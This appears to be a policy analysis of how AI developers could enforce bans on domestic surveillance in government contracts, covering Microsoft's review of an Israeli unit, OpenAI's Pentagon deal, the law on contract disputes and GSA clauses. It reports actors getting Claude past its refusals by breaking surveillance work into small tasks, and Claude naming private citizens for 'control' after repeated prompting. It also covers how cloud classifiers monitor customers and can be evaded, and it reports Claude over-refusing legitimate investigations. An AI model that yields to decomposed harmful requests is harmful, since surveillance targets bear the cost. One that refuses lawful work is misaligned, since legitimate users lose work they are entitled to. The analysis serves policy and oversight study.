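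Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Nobody opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. On 25 September, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

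So a company can act on a breach without reading a customer's data. But business records show only how much a customer stores and which services it buys, not whether the data is phone calls or drone footage. Smith credited the Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself. The earlier review had also examined documents, and had interviewed dozens of employees, without finding a violation. The second review probably turned out differently because the team had a specific allegation to check.

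An AI developer would have even less evidence. Storing a population's phone calls takes an enormous amount of space, but a million emails of 200 words each amount to a few hundred million tokens, the word fragments by which developers usually charge. That much usage would hardly stand out among large business customers.

The cut-off may have achieved little. Berger reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up the data beforehand and had lost no capability. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, cites a Guardian report that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's servers soon after the first story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services.

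Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists changes the company is making, including stronger vetting before national security contracts and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The company is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This review matters because an employee with a government clearance may know about a breach and be legally unable to tell the employer.

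### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI claims that its arrangement with the Pentagon avoids this problem because its cloud-only deployment "will enable us to independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross OpenAI's red lines. The claim has become more important as the Pentagon replaces Claude. By June 2026 the department was about two-thirds of the way through the replacement and was deploying OpenAI's and Google's models across classified networks, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

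Cloud deployment helps OpenAI detect a breach. Each request can pass through OpenAI's classifiers before the model answers, and OpenAI can update the classifiers when it learns of a new kind of misuse. It could do neither reliably if it had given the Pentagon a copy of the model to run on its own devices. Even Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, which is highly critical of the deal, accepts that engineers working alongside the Pentagon arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic had.

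"Verify" still overstates what OpenAI can do. When it announced the deal, some of the technical safeguards were systems it "plans to build", according to *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). A classifier in the cloud can check the records an analyst submits, but not how the Pentagon got them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told Transformer that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets." OpenAI may recognise a file of phone locations if an analyst submits it, but it can't know about a file that the Pentagon analyses with other software before asking the model to write up the results.

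Transformer adds that the Pentagon could probably get around the safeguards. It cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who reported finding ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. That is a fair concern about a customer determined to evade them, but it matters less for an office that believes its work is lawful. Such an office would have no reason to hide what it was doing and would more likely demand that OpenAI turn the safeguard off.

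The word "independently" is also doubtful. OpenAI's on-site staff need clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. If one of them sees a possible breach, the details will probably be classified, so that person may not be able to share them with the company's ordinary lawyers, let alone the public. OpenAI has not published what records it keeps, who sees an alarm, or whether the Pentagon can limit either. OpenAI could more accurately claim that it can detect some violations, particularly obvious or repeated ones.

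Better detection also weakens a developer's legal position. A developer that inspects every request and can block any of them can no longer make Anthropic's argument that it had no means of interfering with military systems. Losing that argument matters more after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusals trained into a model work even where the developer can't see how the model is used, including on a classified network. But the evidence from banned accounts suggests that models are better at refusing requests that sound like surveillance than at refusing the tasks involved in carrying it out.

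Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user but did less well when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies got Claude to help build much of their surveillance software, although it refused their explicit requests to profile people. In the Chinese police case, Claude first refused to produce a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

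Models also refuse too much. In the fraud tests described earlier, a general instruction to protect privacy kept Claude 4.5 from completing many legitimate investigations, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals too. These examples don't measure how often a model would refuse lawful intelligence work, but they suggest that broad training against "surveillance" would stop a good deal of harmless activity.

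Like the classifier, the model can't check whether a court order exists. If it refused every request to trace a person, it would obstruct an agent who had an order, but if it accepted every claim to have one, anyone could get its help by lying. A sensible compromise is to train it to refuse the few uses that hardly any authority could justify, such as ranking protesters by loyalty, and otherwise to ask what legal authority the user has and record the answer.

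Refusal won't necessarily stop the project. ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but status reports that the same user later brought for editing suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. A developer that mainly wants to keep its own model out of such work can accept this, but refusal often won't prevent the surveillance, at least while capable models are free to download.

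### Is monitoring customers also surveillance?

To detect surveillance, a developer has to monitor its customers, who include lawyers, reporters and people who tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the leading AI companies as "unlikely intelligence agencies". The comparison is reasonable because Anthropic's investigators link accounts, work out which government a user probably serves, and sometimes pass what they find to the authorities.

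In the worked example, reviewers would open about 10,000 innocent conversations a month to find 99 violations. Most users would probably prefer that to a service with no checks, but they have some reason to object if nobody tells them about it. Storing conversations also creates a risk, because a government can demand them. A zero-retention agreement protects a customer from such demands, but it also makes that customer harder for the developer to police.

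The draft clause's exception for filters suggests a fair standard of keeping nothing about people who don't match. A developer could likewise delete the scores its classifier gives to conversations it clears, and show reviewers a summary without names before they decide whether to open the full text. It could also publish how many conversations its staff read and how many turned out to be innocent.

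The objection still applies when the customer is a government agency. An agency has secrets to protect but no personal privacy of its own, yet its requests are full of other people's information. If OpenAI kept everything a Pentagon office sent to its model, a private company could end up holding the Ohio cousin's emails to the chemicals broker, which even the government acquired only incidentally. It would be better for the developer to keep only counts and brief records of alarms, and for the full log to stay on the government's system, where an inspector with a clearance and a contractual right of access could read it.

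## What can a developer do when the customer reads the clause differently?

A developer that suspects an ordinary customer of breaking its rules can suspend the account the same day and argue afterwards. A US government agency, however, usually keeps using the model during the dispute. If the developer wins, it will probably get money, perhaps years later, after the surveillance has already happened.

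### A disputed search in Columbus

Suppose a Pentagon office has a contract like OpenAI's, which permits "all lawful purposes" and bans intentional domestic surveillance. The office buys a data broker's file that places 6,000 phones at a march in Columbus, and asks the model which of the phones' owners travel together. The label on the request names a single foreign target. The developer's classifier flags the mismatch, and an engineer with a security clearance confirms it.

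The developer writes to the contracting officer, the official who can bind the government on the contract, to ask whether the contract allows the search. She replies a week later that the office is looking for a foreign agent in the crowd, that its lawyers have approved the search, and that everything else is classified. She may well be right about the law, which does not clearly forbid an agency from buying and analysing such a file. But whether the contract allows the search depends on the clauses in the table.

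| Clause | What it has to settle | What probably happens if the contract is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Is one search of a crowd "surveillance"? | The office uses the government's definitions |
| Order of precedence | Does the ban outrank "all lawful purposes"? | A judge may prefer the more specific term, long after the search |
| Interpretation | Whose reading applies until someone rules? | The office's, because it is the one using the model |
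| Notice | Must the office answer, and by when? | It can answer slowly or vaguely |
| Audit | Who may see the log and the legal advice? | Nobody outside the government |
| Suspension | May the developer block this use in the meantime? | Blocking it could put the developer in breach |
| Termination | May the developer leave? | Usually not, under an ordinary procurement contract |
| Disputes | Who decides, and what can they order? | It depends on the type of contract |

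The clause on interpretation probably matters most and is the easiest to forget. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that under an "any lawful use" contract the government is the first and often the only interpreter when a disputed use occurs. A developer could ask for an agreed list of forbidden uses, such as ranking the people at a march, and a rule that the customer must pause any search resembling one of them until someone decides whether it is allowed. The customer's other work could continue during the pause.

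### Why a contractor usually has to keep working

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, most disagreements go through the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The developer would submit a claim to the contracting officer, who has probably already rejected its argument. The officer normally has 60 days to decide or, if the claim is large, to set a date for deciding. The developer could then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Tillipman says that the contractor typically has to keep performing during the dispute, and that the remedy is usually money.

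The rule sensibly prevents an army's ammunition supplier from stopping deliveries over a disputed invoice. If the supplier turns out to be right, the government can pay it later with interest. But a later payment can't undo surveillance. The developer has lost very little money, and the people harmed are the marchers, who have no part in the contract and will probably never hear of the dispute.

The ban is still worth having in the contract, even where it only repeats the law. OpenAI generally could not sue to enforce the marchers' Fourth Amendment rights. But according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, the company could claim that the government had broken their agreement. The ban therefore gives OpenAI a weak ground for complaint that it would not otherwise have.

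The duty to keep working has exceptions. The standard disputes clause covers claims "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another contract clause can resolve. Some breach claims fall outside that phrase, so the developer might argue that it may stop work. But agencies can use a version of the clause that also covers claims "relating to" the contract, which removes that argument. Judges have also excused contractors who stopped after a serious government breach, such as a long failure to pay. A developer that stopped over a disputed reading of "surveillance" would be much less certain to be excused.

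If a developer stops work and then loses the dispute, the government can terminate the contract for default and charge the developer the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and that being wrong would cost it $200 million. Stopping work then has an expected cost of $60 million and earns it nothing. Some companies would accept that on principle, but shareholders might object. Vague wording makes a developer less certain of winning, so acting on its own reading becomes riskier.

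The government has far more freedom to leave than the developer does, because it can end an ordinary procurement contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong.

Secrecy is another obstacle. *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) concerned a stealth aircraft contract that the Navy had cancelled in 1991. The contractors' defence depended on military secrets that the government would not disclose, and the Supreme Court held that in such a case judges should leave the parties where they stood. The parties settled in 2014. If the Columbus search is classified, the developer may be unable to prove what the office did with the results, and a judge might decline to decide the dispute.

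### What "other transaction" agreements change

The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transactions", agreements for research, prototypes and some production that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Washington Technology. Tillipman notes that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements. The parties can include the Act's procedures but don't have to, so the developer has only the rights to suspend or terminate that it negotiated.

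The developer has its best opportunity to protect itself when negotiating the agreement. It could ask for a right to suspend one disputed use while continuing everything else, a deadline of a few days for senior officials to respond, and a right to leave after a fixed handover period. But the negotiated terms could also give it less protection than the ordinary rules provide. If the agreement has no disputes clause, the developer may not know which court to go to.

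OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". That is misleading for an ordinary federal procurement contract. It may be true of OpenAI's agreement, but the company has not identified the type of contract or published its terms on notice, time to correct a breach, or disputes. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. A right to terminate gives a developer less protection if the government can compel it to keep supplying the model.

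Many developers have no contract with the agency. If the agency uses the model through a contractor such as Palantir, the developer's rights are mostly against the contractor. The developer can threaten to end the contractor's access, but the contractor owes the agency a working product and will want to satisfy both. The developer should therefore require the contractor to include the surveillance ban, and the right to suspend a disputed use, in its agreement with the agency.

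The military has good reason to worry about broad suspension rights. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes fears that subscription deals for missile defence would let contractors shut off or restrict vital systems "for arbitrary reasons". A right to suspend one kind of search of Americans' records, with written reasons, is much less dangerous than a right to switch off the model. A developer that wants the Pentagon to sign should ask only for the narrower right.

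### Whose version of the law?

The office defends the search as lawful, so it matters which version of the law the contract refers to. If the contract follows the law as it changes, the office gains whenever someone loosens a rule. Congress can amend FISA, the president can amend Executive Order 12333, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which drew on readers' research into national security law, argues that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes.

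The paragraphs OpenAI has published offer little support for its claim to have locked in the standards of February 2026. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that the contract's central phrase, "all lawful purposes", refers to the law when the contract is performed, not when it was signed, and cites 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. That is probably the right reading of the phrase on its own, but parties can agree otherwise, and Washington Technology notes that an unpublished term might adopt the listed laws "as in effect on" a particular date.

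Astral Codex Ten also quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company "intended" the phrase to mean the law as it stood when the parties signed. A court would give that intention little weight unless the Pentagon had shared it. If the contract has a sentence that fixes the date of the applicable law, the company could settle most of the argument by publishing it.

Fixing the rules as of a set date can also hurt the developer. Suppose Congress bans purchases of location data in 2027. The Pentagon would have to obey the new statute regardless of the contract. But if the contract used the rules as of 2026, an illegal purchase might not be a breach, in which case the developer could not rely on it to suspend the service. A better clause would require the customer to follow both the listed rules as they stood at signing and any stricter rule adopted later. It should attach copies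 of the old rules so that analysts don't have to search for superseded manuals.

Even when the text of a clause is fixed, its interpretation can change. The word "relevant" in Section 215 had a secret meaning for seven years, although the text was public. Laperruque gives another example, the 2001 Justice Department memos that claimed the government could lawfully conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. The department later withdrew them as unsound, but until then officials treated them as the law. If the office in Columbus were relying on a memo like that, it could sincerely tell the developer that its search was legal.

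A contract could specify that an unpublished legal opinion does not make a use lawful for the purposes of the contract. The Pentagon would object, with some justification, that it cannot publish its legal advice on every operation. The department could instead let an outside lawyer with a security clearance read the opinion and confirm that it exists, covers this use and has not been withdrawn. This would prevent officials from relying on an opinion that doesn't exist, but it wouldn't ensure that the opinion was sound.

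Defining the forbidden act directly avoids most of these difficulties, which is the draft clause's main practical advantage over a ban that depends on other laws. If the contract bans using purchased records to rank the people at a march, the developer doesn't need to know what FISA means or which year's version applies.

### When the filter blocks a lawful search

If the developer's filter blocks the Columbus search before the model answers, the office is the one that has to complain and wait, while the developer can keep its position without doing anything. Tillipman thinks this kind of technical enforcement may achieve what contract terms cannot, because it can prevent the conduct when it matters.

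OpenAI's published contract language leaves unclear whether the company may block a lawful use, and each side could cite it. The permission for "all lawful purposes" is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI would say that its filters are such a protocol. That argument is reasonable, but a filter written last week would be hard to call "well-established". The same sentence also subjects the permission to "operational requirements", which the Pentagon could cite to demand that OpenAI remove the filter. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety systems would be a stronger basis for keeping it, but that phrase comes from the company's description of the deal, not from the published contract language.

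Based on the published wording, the Pentagon probably has the better argument if a search is lawful and the surveillance ban does not cover it. If the ban does cover the search, OpenAI has the better argument, because the filter is then only enforcing a specific restriction that both sides accepted. The parties therefore still need to define surveillance, and the filter affects which side has to wait while they argue over the definition.

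Outside the contract, the Pentagon has considerable leverage. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. She also quotes Sam Altman, who told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a developer that blocks lawful uses must also consider the risk of a security designation.

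The contract could settle the matter in advance. One workable arrangement would leave the filter on by default but let a named senior official override it for a particular search, with written reasons and a permanent record. This would spare the official from calling the developer in the middle of an operation and the developer from having to approve the search. For uses on the agreed list of forbidden examples, the official could override the filter only if lives were at risk. The Pentagon could still abuse the override, but a named official would have to sign for each use.

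### The government's standard terms in late 2026

A developer may not be able to negotiate any of this, because the government increasingly supplies its own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI.

| Version | Permitted government use | Refusals based on the vendor's policies |
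|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Forbidden |
| June draft | The purposes of the particular contract or order | No longer mentioned |
| Final clause, in effect since 19 October | Apparently no return to the March wording | Apparently no return to the March wording |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden most usage policies. It barred AI systems from refusing to produce an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it prevailed over any conflicting commercial terms. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* points out that the draft did not define "lawful Government purpose". But the draft also provided that vendors need not retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer might therefore have been able to keep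 a refusal trained into the model, but would have had to remove a separate filter that did the same thing.

The draft would also have applied to companies with no control over the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it had accepted the supplier's terms by clicking a box and could not renegotiate them.

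Industry objected, and GSA softened the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft limited the government's licence to the work defined in each contract or order. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* adds that GSA also removed the ban on refusals.

GSA issued the final version in late September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Will (2026) describes the changes at length in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and does not mention any return of the March provisions. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from 6 November. A formal rulemaking is due to follow, but GSA has not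 announced the dates.

The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting usage policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A ban on mass surveillance plainly conflicted with a licence for any lawful purpose, but it is much harder to see a conflict with a clause that mainly protects government data. A developer's ban may well still apply, then, if the order doesn't call for surveillance. An agency that wanted surveillance could still write it into the order.

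Other parts of the clause favour the government in a dispute. The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The supplier must also report, within seven days, any material change that degrades the model's performance. A stricter surveillance filter might count as such a change, so the developer could have to report it. After a termination for cause, the supplier can owe the cost of removing its system, but GSA capped this at 25 per cent of the order.

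GSA's clause does not govern agreements that the Pentagon negotiates itself. For those, Hegseth's memo gave officials until about 8 July, 180 days from 9 January, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The deals the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May suggest that such language is now normal in contracts for classified networks. It is unclear whether every contract has it, or whether the department allows exceptions like OpenAI's amendment.

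### Who else could check?

The developer and the office both have a stake in how the clause is read, and only the office has the facts. A third party with access to classified records could help, but most such arrangements are still only ideas.

| Check | What it could do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Read classified records and question officials | Exists, but need not take up a developer's complaint |
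| Developer's cleared staff | Notice misuse in projects they work on | OpenAI says its contract provides for them |
| Pentagon working group with AI companies | Discuss privacy and new capabilities | The Pentagon planned it in March, with no announced power over disputes |
| Independent cleared auditor | Compare the log with the legal authority for each search | An idea, absent from the terms OpenAI has published |
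| Agreed arbiter | Decide within days whether a search may continue | An idea, absent from the terms OpenAI has published |
| Public reporting of exceptions | Show how often a developer relaxes its rules | Partial, since Anthropic has described its exceptions but not counted them |

The Defense Department's inspector general is the strongest existing check. The office can investigate without the developer's help and report to Congress. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, with notice to Congress. President Trump also removed the department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. An inspector general looks mainly for illegality, waste and abuse, so if the Columbus search was lawful but broke the contract, the inspector might reasonably consider it outside the office's remit.

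The contract could let the two sides choose an auditor, a lawyer with a security clearance who would read the search log and the legal advice and tell the developer only whether the office had complied. The FISA court already appoints outside experts to argue before it in classified cases, so a private lawyer could plausibly be allowed to see such records. The government could still withdraw the auditor's clearance, but this would be harder to do quietly if the auditor had a fixed term and a duty to tell Congress if the government ended it early.

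An arbiter with power to order a pause would be harder to get. Federal agencies may agree to binding arbitration only under guidance they have drawn up in consultation with the Attorney General. The Pentagon would also object that a private arbiter is no more accountable to voters than Amodei is. It might accept a judge from the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which already helps parties settle contract disputes. A quick opinion from such a judge would have influence even if it were not binding, because an office that ignored it would find it awkward to explain why later.

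Public reporting requires the least from the Pentagon. Each year, a developer could publish how many government customers have looser surveillance terms, how many alarms its staff raised, and how many disputes ended in the customer's favour. GSA's final clause may limit even these reports. It defines "government usage context" to include records that support "a material inference" about an agency's nonpublic activities, and a count of surveillance alarms at one small agency could support such an inference. Totals across all agencies would reveal much less, and a developer should secure the right to publish them before it signs the contract.
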